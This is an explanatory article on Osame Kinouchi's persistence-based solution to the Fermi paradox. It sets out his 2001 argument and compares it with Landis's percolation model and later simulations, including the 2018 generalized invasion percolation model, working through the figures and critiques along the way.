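# Kinouchi's persistence solution to the Fermi paradox

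## The Fermi paradox and Kinouchi's 2001 argument

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the short time a civilization would need to colonize the galaxy and the absence of any sign that one has. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. The astronomer Michael Hart gave the argument its usual modern form in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). He started from what he called Fact A, that no beings from outer space live on Earth now, and then estimated how long humans would need to spread through the galaxy if they were the first to try. In his scenario, expeditions leave for the hundred nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and the colonies there send out their own expeditions. At a tenth of the speed of light, with no pauses between voyages, the frontier would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000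 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that time. Any civilization that set out more than 2 million years ago would therefore have had time to reach Earth, and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) opens with the same figures.

Hart considered and rejected four other kinds of explanation: that space travel is infeasible, that aliens choose not to come, that they set out too recently, and that they came in the past and left. He concluded that humans are probably the first civilization in the galaxy. He added in a parenthesis that "there is no real chance of the Sun being accidentally overlooked," because if the inhabitants of one nearby system ignored it, an expedition from another would arrive within a few thousand years.

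Later authors have allowed more time for colonization. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, compares a range of 1 million to 100 million years with the age of the Earth, 4.46 billion years. Even at the slow end, a civilization could have colonized the galaxy more than forty times since the Earth formed. Ćirković adds that the median Earth-like planet is about 1.9 billion years older than ours, so other civilizations should have had a long head start.

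In *Persistence solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects* (2001), Osame Kinouchi, a physicist at the University of São Paulo's campus in Ribeirão Preto, responded to the slow estimate of about a hundred million years. He argued that colonists could have spread through the galaxy and still have missed the Sun and a large region around it, without disputing the travel times. The paper is a two-page preprint without figures, which he posted on arXiv in December 2001, revised once to correct a definition, and never published in a journal. It contains no simulation results. Kinouchi wrote that he was running simulations and would report them elsewhere, but *Invasion percolation solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects* (Galera, Galanti and Kinouchi, 2018) proposed a different model. The 2001 argument therefore rests on an analogy, a formula and a short description of a model.

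Kinouchi asks the reader to imagine belonging to an uncontacted Amazonian tribe. A civilization whose aircraft fly at 1,000 kilometres an hour can reach the far side of the Earth in about twenty hours, so it has had time to reach every part of the globe, yet nobody has come. A member of the tribe who reasoned as Hart did would wrongly conclude that no global civilization exists. The civilization is spread very unevenly, as photographs of the Earth at night show. Kinouchi mentions a Brazilian government estimate of two hundred uncontacted populations in Amazonia, and notes that people live on only 6,000 of Indonesia's 17,000 islands.

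The analogy fairly illustrates that enough time to reach any given place may not be enough to reach every place. It is weaker evidence of how often colonists miss a place altogether. Hart drew the opposite lesson from Earth, describing humans as a species that "has explored and colonized every portion of the globe it could". The two descriptions are compatible because they concern different waves of settlement. The tribe's ancestors settled the Amazon long before aircraft existed, so humans did reach it. Colonists would have missed the Earth altogether only if every wave of them had passed it by.

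### Persistence

To express the analogy in physical terms, Kinouchi used the concept of persistence from statistical physics. When a process spreads over many sites, persistence is the fraction of sites it has never reached by time t. In an epidemic, as Juhász and Kovács (2020) point out in *Scaling of local persistence in the disordered contact process*, it is the probability that a given person has not yet been infected. In a galaxy, it would be the probability that no colonist has yet reached a given star.

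The simplest expectation is that this share falls exponentially, with the process reaching the same fraction of the remaining sites in each unit of time. Kinouchi observed that in some systems it falls only as a power of time, and wrote it as

P(t) = P∞ + C t^(−θ)

Here P∞ is the share of sites that colonists never reach. The second term is the share they have not reached yet but eventually will. The constant C sets the size of that term, and the persistence exponent θ sets how quickly it shrinks, so a smaller θ means these sites tend to wait longer to be colonized. The formula can only describe late times, because t^(−θ) grows without limit as t approaches zero.

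Kinouchi draws two conclusions from it. Some sites stay unvisited forever, and colonists reach the others so slowly that a substantial number can still be waiting after a very long time. (He also argues that humanity's independence is itself a sign that the Earth is an untypical site.)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that P∞ = 0, C = 1 and θ = 0.25. At t = 1 every site is unvisited. At t = 1,000 the unvisited share is 1,000^(−0.25), or about 18%. If the share instead fell exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time, it would be around 10^(−434) by then, which means no unvisited sites in a galaxy of a few hundred billion stars. Even an exponential decay a hundred times slower would leave only about 0.005% of sites unvisited.

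The 18% comes entirely from the choice of θ, and Kinouchi gives no value of θ or P∞ for a galaxy. The work he cites for the formula does not support this use of it either. In *Persistence in the One-Dimensional A + B → ∅ Reaction-Diffusion Model*, O'Donoghue and Bray studied two types of particle that wander at random along a line and destroy each other when an A meets a B. They found that the fraction of sites where no annihilation has occurred follows the form "constant plus t^(−θ)", with θ about 0.12 when particles are dense and about 0.25 when they are sparse. A particle can cross a site without being destroyed there, so a site with no annihilation may still have been visited. For the fraction of sites that no particle has visited, O'Donoghue and Bray predicted a decay of the form exp(−const × t^(1/4)) when particles are sparse, which is slower than an ordinary exponential but eventually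 faster than any power law. Their simulations were too noisy to confirm the exponent directly, but agreed fairly well with the theory once they used the measured density of surviving particles in it.

Their calculation also indicates that, in this model, some processes leave many sites unvisited for a long time because the wanderers die out. If the wanderers never die, the unvisited share of the line falls as exp(−const × √t). If their number falls in proportion to 1/√t, the unvisited share falls more slowly, as a power law. If they disappear faster than that, some sites are never visited.

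Kinouchi also cites *Spatial distribution of persistent sites*, in which Manoj and Ray examined identical particles on a line that vanish in pairs when they meet. The unvisited share of the line does fall as a power law in this model, with θ = 3/8, and the unvisited sites cluster in a fractal pattern over distances that grow with the square root of time. Kinouchi needs this kind of clustering to infer that the Sun's neighbours are probably unvisited too, and he bases his advice to SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, on that inference. But the particles in this model only decrease in number, whereas a colonizing civilization multiplies.

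### The branching model

Kinouchi's own model allows civilizations to multiply. He scatters N points at random on a plane, each either empty or occupied by a technological civilization. An empty point gives rise to a civilization at rate ε. An occupied point loses its civilization at rate q, founds a new colony at rate p, and otherwise stays as it is, at rate 1 − q − p. Civilizations emerge independently far less often than colonies die or reproduce, so Kinouchi sets ε to zero and starts with a few civilizations already in place.

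After one step, a colony has become an average of σ = (1 − q − p) + 2p = 1 + p − q colonies. The model is a branching process, in which each unit dies, stays or produces another at fixed rates. Physicists call it supercritical if σ is above one and subcritical if σ is below one.

Suppose that p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, so that σ = 1.2. The expected number of colonies descended from one founder grows by 20% a step, reaching about 6 after ten steps and about 80 million after a hundred. Success is still not certain, because the founding colony may die before it has spread. Let x be the probability that its whole line eventually dies out. The founder can die at once, with probability q. It can stay as it is and have its line die out later, which contributes (1 − q − p)x. Or it can found a second colony, in which case both lines must die out, which contributes px². Hence

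x = q + (1 − q − p)x + px²

The solution below one is x = q/p, which is one third here. The probability that five independent founding colonies all fail is therefore (1/3)^5, or about 0.4%, so a civilization that starts from several colonies is almost certain to become established.

If the values are swapped, so that p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, σ is 0.8. The expected number of colonies falls to about 0.11 after ten steps, and the line is certain to die out. Over its lifetime, it has an average of 1.5 colonies in total, including the founder. Kinouchi equates this case with the usual solution to the paradox, in which the galaxy is empty because colonization fails. His own solution concerns the supercritical case.

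All these figures are for growth with unlimited room. Kinouchi acknowledges that exponential growth is only a first approximation, since colonies use up the empty points and their positions are correlated. He then writes that, because of persistence, "large regions will remain not colonized for considerable time intervals". He assumes that persistence, which is known from other systems, also occurs in this one. The model as he describes it does not establish this.

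The description also needs a rule for where a daughter colony goes, which Kinouchi does not give. If it can land anywhere on the plane, distance has no effect and nothing keeps a large region empty while the rest fills up. If it has to land close to its parent, colonies spread outwards and reach distant regions later. Whether those regions stay empty long enough to explain the Fermi paradox is a question about persistence in a spreading process, which physicists had begun to study before Kinouchi wrote.

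### Persistence in the contact process

If ε is zero and each daughter colony is on a neighbouring point, Kinouchi's model is very nearly the contact process, a standard model of epidemics. In the contact process, each site on a grid is active or inactive. An active site becomes inactive at one fixed rate and activates its inactive neighbours at another, and activity can sustain itself only if the ratio of the activation rate to the deactivation rate exceeds a critical value. The contact process belongs to the directed percolation family of models, which behave alike near their critical points.

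Hinrichsen and Koduvely (1997), in *Numerical Study of Local and Global Persistence in Directed Percolation*, simulated one-dimensional members of this family, starting with active sites scattered at random, and counted the sites that had never become active. At the critical point, the count fell as a power of time, with θ about 1.5. They argued that below the critical point, activity dies out before it has spread everywhere, so the share of never-active sites levels off at a constant. Above it, they argued, the gaps between active sites have a limited size, so the share falls exponentially. Fuchs, Schelter and colleagues (2008), in *Local Persistence in the Directed Percolation Universality Class*, later simulated the one-dimensional contact process on both sides of the critical point, and their results matched both predictions.

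In a uniform setting, the power law holds only at the critical point. Unvisited sites disappear fastest in Kinouchi's supercritical case, where colonization is well above that point. Fuchs and colleagues also solved a simplified version in which daughter colonies can land anywhere, so position doesn't matter. For the example with p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, their solution implies that the unvisited share falls by about 18% a step once the number of colonies has settled down. A hundred further steps reduce it by a factor of nearly 500 million.

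Even a civilization at the critical point would not leave many sites untouched. Fuchs and colleagues put θ in one dimension at 1.512. In two and three dimensions, the cases relevant to a galaxy, they could not confirm that the decay is a power law. Assuming it is, they estimated that θ must be at least about 1.6 in two dimensions and 1.4 to 1.5 in three. Grassberger (2009), in *Local persistence in directed percolation*, used better algorithms and found the same strong deviations from a simple power law in two and three dimensions. However, Bray, Majumdar and Schehr, in their review *Persistence and First-Passage Properties in Non-equilibrium Systems* (2013), say the numerical results suggest a power law at the critical point in every dimension. If θ is 1.5 in the earlier example, instead of 0.25, a thousandfold increase in time leaves about one site in 32,000. Colonization would also have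 to be exactly at the point between dying out and taking hold, and Kinouchi gives no reason why it should be.

These simulations began with activity spread over the whole grid, whereas a galactic civilization presumably begins in one place. Heydenreich, Hirsch and Valesin (2017) describe and refine a theorem for that case in *Uniformity of hitting times of the contact process*. If the process is above its critical point and the line of the first active site survives, the region that activity has reached at least once expands at a steady speed in each direction and approaches a fixed shape. Any untouched sites within that shape lie in a margin at the edge that is thin compared with the whole region. Heydenreich and colleagues proved that growth near the edge is also orderly, in that activity nearly always reaches widely spaced sites along a straight line in order of distance. This is close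 to Hart's picture of an expanding frontier, and it holds even though colonies behind the frontier keep dying.

Both the theorem and the exponential decay depend on every site being equally easy to colonize, which is unlikely to be true of stars. Juhász and Kovács studied a contact process with fixed random differences between sites. Even when such a process spreads well overall, it contains a few regions too poor for activity to sustain itself. The time activity needs to reach the centre of such a region grows exponentially with the region's radius. Large poor regions are rare, but they take so long to penetrate that they account for most of the unvisited share at late times. On a line, the unvisited share therefore falls as a power law, even above the critical point. In d ≥ 2 dimensions, it falls as exp(−C[ln(t/t₀)]^d), where C and t₀ are constants. This is faster than a power law but far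 slower than an exponential, and their simulations agreed with it.

This effect requires some regions to be bad enough that colonies there would die out if left to themselves. Heydenreich and colleagues note that the shape theorem still applies if the rate of spread varies randomly from place to place but its lowest value is above the critical one.

Removing sites has a stronger effect. If not too many are removed, the remaining sites form one large connected network and many small, isolated fragments. Colonists on the network can never reach the fragments, so a constant share of sites stays unvisited. The network also has branches that join it at a single point, and Juhász and Kovács found that the slow entry of activity into these branches produces a power law. Together these give a constant plus a power law, the form of Kinouchi's equation, in a process well above its critical point. But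 this result depends on gaps in the set of sites that colonists can use, and the 2001 model has none. The random spacing of its points would isolate some of them if ships had a maximum range, but Kinouchi does not set one.

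## Landis's percolation model and how Kinouchi's idea differs from it

Geoffrey Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, had already proposed a model that does have such gaps, which are colonies whose inhabitants do not want to colonize any further. Landis worked at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland and first presented the model at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He objected that most explanations of the paradox require all civilizations to share the same motives for a very long time, and fail if a single one decides to colonize the galaxy. He wanted an explanation that allows civilizations to have different motives.

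Landis assumes that interstellar travel is possible but difficult. Ships therefore have a maximum range, and each star has only a small number N of suitable stars within reach. A colony needs many hundreds of years to develop ships of its own, and by then its culture is independent of its founders'. Colonists cannot settle a star that others already occupy.

Each new colony becomes a colonizing one with probability P, or a non-colonizing one with probability 1 − P. A colonizing colony settles every unoccupied star within range. Colonists who run out of unoccupied stars within range also lose the drive to colonize, and no colony in the model ever regains it.

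To estimate N, Landis looked in a 1969 star catalogue for single stars similar to the Sun. He found five within 30 light-years, so he took N to be about 5. He said there was no reliable way to estimate P. He thought humans were equally likely to destroy themselves, to survive without expanding into space, or to keep expanding until they can reach the stars, so he guessed that P was 1/3.

### The critical probability

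Percolation theory is the study of when randomly open sites on a network join into a cluster that spans it. In Landis's model, a site is open, with probability P, if a colony there would go on to colonize others. Colonization can only advance along chains of neighbouring open sites. If P is small, these chains are short. If P is above a critical value, p_c, some of them join into a cluster that extends without limit.

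On a cubic lattice, where each site has six neighbours, p_c is about 0.312. A rough calculation shows why it is in this range. Colonists who arrive from one neighbour can settle at most five others, and on average 5P of those new colonies will be colonizing. If colonies never competed for the same stars, the threshold would be P = 0.2, where this average equals one, just as the threshold in Kinouchi's branching model is σ = 1. On a lattice, several colonies can often reach the same star but only one can settle it, so P has to be higher.

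Below p_c, colonization always stops after a finite number of colonies, and the outermost ones are all non-colonizing. Well above p_c, the settled region can grow forever, leaving only small voids. Close to p_c, both the settled regions and the voids can be extremely large, with ragged, fractal shapes. Earth could be unvisited in all three cases. Landis illustrated the model with a simulation on a cubic lattice at P = 1/3, slightly above p_c.

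The smallest possible void is a single star with six neighbours. Suppose that colonists approach from the left and settle the left-hand neighbour, which turns out to be non-colonizing and sends no ships on. Other colonists go around and settle the remaining five neighbours from the far side. If all five are non-colonizing too, the star in the middle stays empty, and under Landis's rules it will stay empty forever. At P = 1/3, the probability that all six neighbours are non-colonizing is (2/3)^6, or about 8.8%. Colonists can therefore never reach at least 8.8% of the stars, however long they have. (Landis's paper gives the probability as P^N, which would be only 0.14%, but his own rule implies (1 − P)^N.)

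Larger voids need more non-colonizing neighbours. Two adjacent stars have ten neighbours between them, and the probability that all ten are non-colonizing is about 1.7%. A cube of 27 stars has 54 neighbours, and the probability falls to about 3 in 10 billion. Large voids become common only near p_c, where the chains of colonizing stars are sparse enough to leave wide spaces between them. The voids also shrink quickly as P rises. At P = 0.5, about 1.6% of stars have six non-colonizing neighbours, and at P = 0.9 only one in a million does.

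Landis remarked that his guesses for N and P put the galaxy very near the critical point. But nothing in the model explains why the galaxy should be there, and a moderately different value of either parameter would remove the large voids or stop colonization early.

### How the two ideas differ

In Landis's model, an empty region surrounded by non-colonizing colonies stays empty permanently. In Kinouchi's branching model, any colony can found another at any step, so a point is empty only because no colonist has come yet, and an empty region can shrink. Kinouchi's formula also includes a permanently unvisited share, P∞. The branching model does not produce this share when colonization succeeds, but Landis's non-colonizing colonies would account for it.

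Landis also relies openly on an assumption about culture, the value of P. Kinouchi wrote that persistence solves the paradox "without appealing to non-testable sociological assumptions" such as the zoo hypothesis, in which aliens deliberately leave the Earth alone. His argument assumes nothing about how aliens regard the Earth, but the rates at which his colonies reproduce and die are sociological assumptions that nobody can currently test. Kinouchi also uses the same rates for every colony, whereas Landis's colonies differ in whether they expand.

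In Landis's model, a void borders on inhabited stars and may contain only one star, so the nearest civilization could be at a neighbouring star and not travel. Kinouchi instead expects the Sun's neighbours to be uninhabited.

Kinouchi's 2001 paper does not cite Landis, but later authors treated their ideas as the same. In his 2009 review, Ćirković wrote that both men had studied forms of colonization that can leave large empty bubbles among settled regions, and he called this persistence. Vukotić and Ćirković (2012), in *Astrobiological Complexity with Probabilistic Cellular Automata*, instead credited Landis and Kinouchi with a "percolation" solution. That description is wrong for Kinouchi's paper, which combines a branching process with an appeal to persistence and has no blocked sites or critical share of open sites. Kinouchi and his co-authors adopted percolation only in 2018.

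Vukotić and Ćirković also reported that their own simulation essentially confirmed the conclusions of both. They divided a ring of the galaxy, about 20,000 to 33,000 light-years from the centre, into square cells. Each cell had no life, simple life, complex life or a technological civilization. Civilizations could spread to adjacent cells, die out, or fall victim to disasters such as gamma-ray bursts. Late in the simulated history, large clusters of civilizations occupied only about half of the area they spanned.

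This supports the idea that a settled region can have many holes, but it is weaker evidence for either Landis's or Kinouchi's explanation of them. Civilizations in the simulation typically last about 20 million years, so some of the empty cells may once have held one. Vukotić and Ćirković counted the cells occupied at a given time, so their count does not show how many had never been visited.

### Whether the voids last

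Landis expected that more detailed models would have different critical probabilities but the same overall features. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, tested this by making two changes to the model. He first ran it unchanged, with six neighbours per star and P = 1/3, and colonization stopped once non-colonizing colonies had enclosed all the colonizing ones. This can happen even when P is slightly above p_c. For example, there is an 8.8% chance that all six of the first civilization's neighbours are non-colonizing.

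Wiley then gave each colony a lifetime of 20 steps. When a non-colonizing colony on the boundary died, colonists from behind it could settle its star and continue outwards, and they eventually filled the space. He got the same result when colonies lived forever but had a 1% chance per step of switching between colonizing and non-colonizing. The space filled faster with both changes than with either alone. But if colonies die too soon, the civilization disappears before it has spread everywhere.

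These results show that Landis's voids are permanent only if non-colonizing colonies never die and never start colonizing. They do not show how many years a void would last, because Wiley's steps have no fixed length in years. But a rough calculation suggests that the requirement is severe. If six colonies surround an empty star and each has a 1% chance per step of becoming colonizing, the first switch comes after about 17 steps on average. The chance that none has switched after 100 steps is about 0.2%. For the star to stay isolated for an average of a billion years, each of the six would have to keep its policy for an average of 6 billion years, longer than the Earth has existed. A larger void has more colonies around it, and any of them could start to settle it.

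Landis suggested that a civilization that has gone millions of years without colonizing has probably become stable and lost the urge to colonize. That could well be true of most such civilizations, but a void can last only if it is true of every civilization on its boundary.

Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, objected to the assumption that colonies act independently. He described a programme of robotic probes that build copies of themselves, travel up to 100 light-years at a time and stay in contact. About 15,000 stars lie within 100 light-years of Earth, so each base would have far more than five targets. Bases that detected an unexplored region could also send more probes there. Barlow is right that percolation is a poor model of such a programme, but his objection applies only if a civilization can keep its probes coordinated over millions of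 years. Landis assumed that a civilization could not control even its nearest colonies.

### Real stars

Landis's lattice gives every star the same number of neighbours. Cartin (2014), in *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood*, replaced it with the actual positions of 5,481 star systems within 40 parsecs (about 130 light-years) of the Sun. He also ran the model on a subset of 2,182 "bright" systems, which are single stars ranging from somewhat cooler than the Sun to the hottest types. He linked any two systems within a ship's maximum range of each other, opened each system with probability p, and measured the cluster containing the Sun. He ran 1,000 trials for each range.

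| Systems included | Ship range (parsecs) | Average number of neighbours | Lowest p at which colonists reach the Sun | Systems in the Sun's cluster if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 1.84 | 0.390 | 91 |
| All | 3 | 5.83 | 0.146 | 2,111 |
| All | 4 | 13.4 | 0.088 | 5,138 |
| Bright | 4 | 3.11 | 0.422 | 8 |
| Bright | 5 | 5.88 | 0.246 | 1,926 |
| Bright | 6 | 10.4 | 0.168 | 2,158 |

The lowest values of p probably mark the points where the Sun's average cluster becomes noticeable. They cannot be strict limits, because at any p above zero the Sun and one of its neighbours could both be open.

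The outcome depends strongly on the range of the ships. When Cartin included all systems, increasing the range from 3 to 4 parsecs more than doubled the average number of neighbours. Landis's guess of P = 1/3 is close to critical with six neighbours, but it would be far above critical with thirteen. For the galaxy to be near the critical point, the ships' range and the colonists' motivation would have to match quite closely. The voids in such models can also be fairly small. Cartin notes that Hair and Hedman, who allowed diagonal moves on a cubic lattice, found voids of up to 30 light-years.

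Cartin concluded that colonists could plausibly have missed the Sun. He wrote that at p = 1/3 they might miss it by chance no matter how far their ships could travel. That result comes largely from his version of the rule. In Landis's model, a colonizing colony settles every star within reach, whereas in Cartin's, a star that is not open stays empty even if colonies surround it. Colonists in Cartin's model therefore miss the Sun at least two times in three when p = 1/3.

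His result for p = 1 does not have this problem, because every system is open and only distance matters. If colonists want bright stars and their ships can travel 4.2 parsecs, the Sun belongs to an isolated group of eight stars, while the largest cluster nearby has 922. At 4.3 parsecs, the two groups join. A civilization could therefore settle hundreds of nearby stars but fail to reach the Sun because its ships' range was a third of a light-year too short.

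### Moving stars

Such a gap would not last long, because stars move relative to one another at around 30 kilometres a second, or about 30 parsecs in a million years. Landis knew that his model ignored this drift, which he said would rearrange the stars in about a million years. He again argued that civilizations that had gone so long without colonizing would probably never start.

Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, argue that models with fixed stars cannot show that large empty regions last, because stars carry their settlements into new neighbourhoods. The exception is very fast colonization, during which the stars hardly move. They also reject explanations in which every settlement permanently loses interest in expanding. Landis's model depends on a similar assumption, because even its colonizing colonies stop for good once no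 empty stars are within range. If some of them resume when an empty star drifts into range, the voids begin to fill.

In their own model, ships have a limited range and speed, and only a fraction f of systems are suitable for settlement. If suitable systems are rare, settlers may have to wait for one to come within range. The average wait is

T = 1/(π f ρ v d²)

where ρ is the number of stars per unit of volume, v is the typical speed of the stars and d is the range of the ships. Suppose that one system in a hundred is suitable and ships can travel 10 light-years. With the stellar density and speed that Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues use, most settlements have no suitable system within range at a given moment, but one comes within range about every 1.4 million years. This is a short time compared with the age of the galaxy. As long as settlements last indefinitely, Carroll-Nellenback and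 colleagues found that they readily fill the galaxy, even under conservative assumptions about the ships.

The result changed when they gave settlements a finite lifetime. The galaxy could then reach a steady state in which settlers occupied some suitable systems and left others empty. Areas with more suitable systems than average supported long-lived clusters of settlements, surrounded by large unsettled regions. Colony death opens Landis's voids to settlement, as Wiley found, but it can also keep a region empty if suitable systems there are too sparse for settlers to replace the colonies they lose. Kinouchi's model includes colony death and Landis's does not, so the 2019 model is closer to Kinouchi's in this respect.

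However, colonists may once have visited a region that is empty now. In Kinouchi's own model, if p = 0.3, q = 0.1 and daughter colonies can land anywhere, the settled share levels off at 1 − q/p, or two thirds. A third of the points are empty at any given time, but almost all of them have had a colony before. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues allow that settlers on Earth could have come and gone so long ago that geological processes have erased the evidence. This is consistent with Hart's Fact A, that no aliens live on Earth now, but it does not require the Earth to be a persistent site in Kinouchi's sense.

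## Kinouchi's revised model of 2018

In April 2018 Kinouchi returned to the paradox in a paper with Galera and another co-author in the *International Journal of Astrobiology*. They kept the central idea of 2001 but called its branching model "defective", without explaining the defect. Their replacement, generalized invasion percolation (GIP), adds differences between sites and a rule for where new colonies can go.

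### How the model works

Ordinary invasion percolation, which Wilkinson and Willemsen introduced in 1983, gives every site on a grid a random resistance. The invader always takes the least resistant site on its boundary, so it goes around high-resistance areas and leaves holes of many sizes. GIP makes this choice probabilistic.

Galera and colleagues used a square grid of 100 × 100 cells, each 10 light-years wide, so the grid represents a region 1,000 light-years across. One time step is 1,000 years. Each cell has a barrier E, a random number between 0 and 1 that never changes. When a colony tries to settle a neighbouring empty cell, it succeeds with probability

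exp(−βE)

and a settled cell stays settled for good.

The parameter β sets how much the barriers matter. A cell takes exp(βE) attempts on average, so every attempt succeeds when β is zero, and small differences in E produce large differences in waiting time when β is large. At β = 25, a cell with E = 0.1 takes about 12 attempts, and a cell with E = 0.5 takes about 270,000. If a single colony makes one attempt per step, those waits are 12,000 years and 270 million years. The hardest cells would take about 72 trillion years.

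At small β, the simulated settlements formed compact clusters. Above β ≈ 15, they left large voids. The void sizes followed a power law, with many small voids, few large ones, and no typical size. Colonization time grew exponentially with β.

Landis's model produces large voids only if the share of colonies that go on to colonize happens to be close to the critical probability. GIP doesn't require this coincidence. Colonists overcome low barriers soon and higher ones later, so the share of cells open to them rises with time and passes through the critical value. The largest voids should appear around then and later begin to fill.

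### The dispute with Hair and Hedman

Hair and Hedman (2012), in *Spatial dispersion of interstellar civilizations*, had already tested the void explanation and rejected it. In their three-dimensional model, every settled system could colonize others at each step, with a fixed probability of success. In 250 steps, representing 250,000 years, the civilization spread about 500 light-years. At that rate it would cross the galaxy in less than 50 million years. Large voids appeared at first, but most filled in. In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, Hair and Hedman report that the largest interior void was about 30 light-years across. They thought Earth was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in such a small void, since humans have been broadcasting radio for about a century.

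Galera and colleagues replied that large voids persist because barriers are unequal, and that Hair and Hedman had given every attempt the same chance of success. A simple calculation supports them. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and an empty system has six settled neighbours that each try once per step, the probability that it is still empty after 100 steps is 0.9^600, or about 3 in 10^28. A lower chance of success would not preserve large voids, because it would slow the frontier as well as the filling of the voids behind it.

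Unequal barriers change this result completely. Take a cell with k settled neighbours, each making one attempt per step. Averaged over all possible barriers, the probability that the cell is still empty after n steps is approximately

P(n) ≈ 1 − [ln(kn) + 0.58]/β

as long as kn is well above one and well below e^β. With four settled neighbours and β = 25, this is 74% after 100,000 years, 55% after 10 million years, 37% after a billion and 28% after 10 billion. Each tenfold increase in time removes only about 9 percentage points.

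Kinouchi assumed this kind of slow decay in 2001, but his branching model did not produce it. The decay here is even slower than a power law. But it depends on assuming that the hardest cells take tens of billions of times as many attempts as the easiest, and nobody knows whether stars differ by anything like that much.

A high share of empty cells also doesn't guarantee large voids. If colonists have surrounded a square block of nine cells, 30 light-years wide, for 10 billion years, the whole block is unvisited only if all eight outer cells have resisted colonization. When colonists can move in four directions, the probability of this is about 1 in 10,000. For a block 50 light-years wide, with 16 outer cells, it is about 1 in 60 million. Voids with irregular shapes can be larger, but by this stage the hard cells are too sparse to join up over long distances.

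These figures assume that each cell's barrier is independent of its neighbours'. If hard cells came in groups, for instance because some parts of the galaxy have few suitable planets, larger voids could survive.

### How large the voids can get

GIP is closely related to first-passage percolation, in which a process spreads across a grid and takes a random time to cross each link between sites. The main difference is that GIP places the barriers at the sites rather than on the links. Villarrubia, Álvarez Domenech and colleagues (2019), in *First-Passage Percolation under extreme disorder*, simulated first-passage percolation on a two-dimensional grid with crossing times that ranged over many orders of magnitude. Over short distances, the region the process reached looked like a percolation cluster, with many cavities. Over long distances, the region was compact, and its inner holes filled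 in over time.

The distance at which one pattern gives way to the other limits the size of the voids. Villarrubia-Moreno and Córdoba-Torres (2024), in *Unified theory for the scaling of the crossover between strong and weak*, derived a formula for it. If the crossing times are exp(βE), with E spread evenly between 0 and 1, the distance in cells is roughly

L = (βp_c / ln 2 − 1)^ν

where p_c is the critical probability and ν is a standard exponent from percolation theory, equal to 4/3 in two dimensions. The formula leaves out a constant factor, but their simulations suggest that it is close to one. They derived the formula for barriers on links, so its application to GIP is approximate. The table uses p_c = 0.593, the critical probability for sites on a square grid with four neighbours each.

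| β | Average attempts at E = 0.5 | L in cells | L in light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 5 | 50 |
| 15 | 1,800 | 27 | 270 |
| 25 | 270,000 | 56 | 560 |
| 50 | 72 billion | 145 | 1,450 |

These estimates fit the finding that large voids appear above β ≈ 15, where L is more than a quarter of the grid's width. At β = 25, L is more than half the width, so the grid is too small to show how the pattern changes over longer distances. In a galactic disc 60,000 light-years across, the same model should produce a mostly solid settled region with voids no more than several hundred light-years wide.

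A higher β gives larger voids but makes settlement far slower. For L to reach a tenth of the width of the disc, β would have to be about 140. A single colony would then take more than a billion years to settle even a cell with E = 0.1.

Damron, Gold and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the number and size of holes in the growing ball* that first-passage percolation always leaves holes in the growing region unless every link takes the same time to cross, and that the number of holes grows at least as fast as the region's outer surface. But the holes become negligible in size compared with the whole region. If the region's limiting shape is suitably curved, as mathematicians believe but have not proved, the largest hole in two dimensions grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of time.

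The real galaxy also has a third dimension, which gives colonists more ways around an obstacle. The disc is about 1,000 light-years thick, or 100 of the model's cells. On a cubic lattice, p_c is 0.312 and ν is about 0.88, so at β = 25 the formula gives L = 10.25^0.88 ≈ 7.8 cells, or about 80 light-years. This is much closer to Hair and Hedman's 30 light-years than to the size of the large voids on the two-dimensional grid. A void of this size would still contain around a thousand stars, so the Sun could be in one.

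### How long colonization would take

Galera and colleagues estimated that a civilization would need about 10^10 years to colonize the galaxy, which is roughly the galaxy's age. They multiplied the 10^7 years for the grid by 2,800 to allow for the galaxy's larger area. That factor corresponds to a disc about 60,000 light-years across.

In the model, all colonies act in parallel, so a larger region has more colonies at work on its frontier. The time should therefore grow with distance, as in first-passage percolation, where Damron and colleagues note that the radius of the region is proportional to time. Multiplying by area would make sense if colonies took turns. The disc is 60 times as wide as the grid, which suggests about 600 million years. A civilization that starts at the edge of the disc has twice as far to go and needs about 1.2 billion years.

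Colonization would still be much slower than in Hart's scenario or Hair and Hedman's. But a billion years is well within the age of the galaxy, and according to Ćirković, the median Earth-like planet is 1.9 billion years older than ours. On this estimate, an early civilization has had time to reach every part of the disc, so the model has to rely on its voids to explain why none has reached Earth.

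The starting figure of 10^7 years is also a problem. A single colony needs (e^β − 1)/β attempts to settle a cell, averaged over all barriers. At β = 25 this is 2.9 billion attempts, which would take 2.9 trillion years at 1,000 years per attempt, almost 300,000 times the 10^7 years quoted for the whole grid. The average falls to 10^7 years only at β ≈ 12, below the range in which large voids appear.

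Part of the mismatch arises because the hardest cells account for most of the average, and colonists can go around those cells. To cross a large grid, they only have to overcome barriers up to about p_c. If each cell has four neighbours, p_c is about 0.59, and a single colony takes 2.7 billion years to overcome a barrier that high at β = 25. If colonists can also move diagonally, p_c falls to 0.41 and the wait to about 26 million years. The quoted figure is therefore plausible as the time to cross the grid with diagonal moves, but much too short for colonists to fill the grid.

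With four neighbours, colonists might need billions of years to travel 1,000 light-years. Lack of time, an explanation Hart rejected, would then account for their absence from most of the galaxy, and voids would hardly matter.

### Technology, range and colony death

Galera and colleagues acknowledge three simplifications: β never falls as technology improves, colonies can reach only neighbouring cells, and colonies never die.

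The fixed β may be the most serious of these. If better technology halved β from 25 to 12.5, a barrier of 0.5 would take about 520 attempts instead of 270,000. Even the hardest cells would take a single colony about 270 million years, instead of 72 trillion. A civilization that made this improvement a billion years ago would have filled nearly all of its voids by now. The voids last only if colonists go hundreds of millions of years without getting better at the tasks they fail at.

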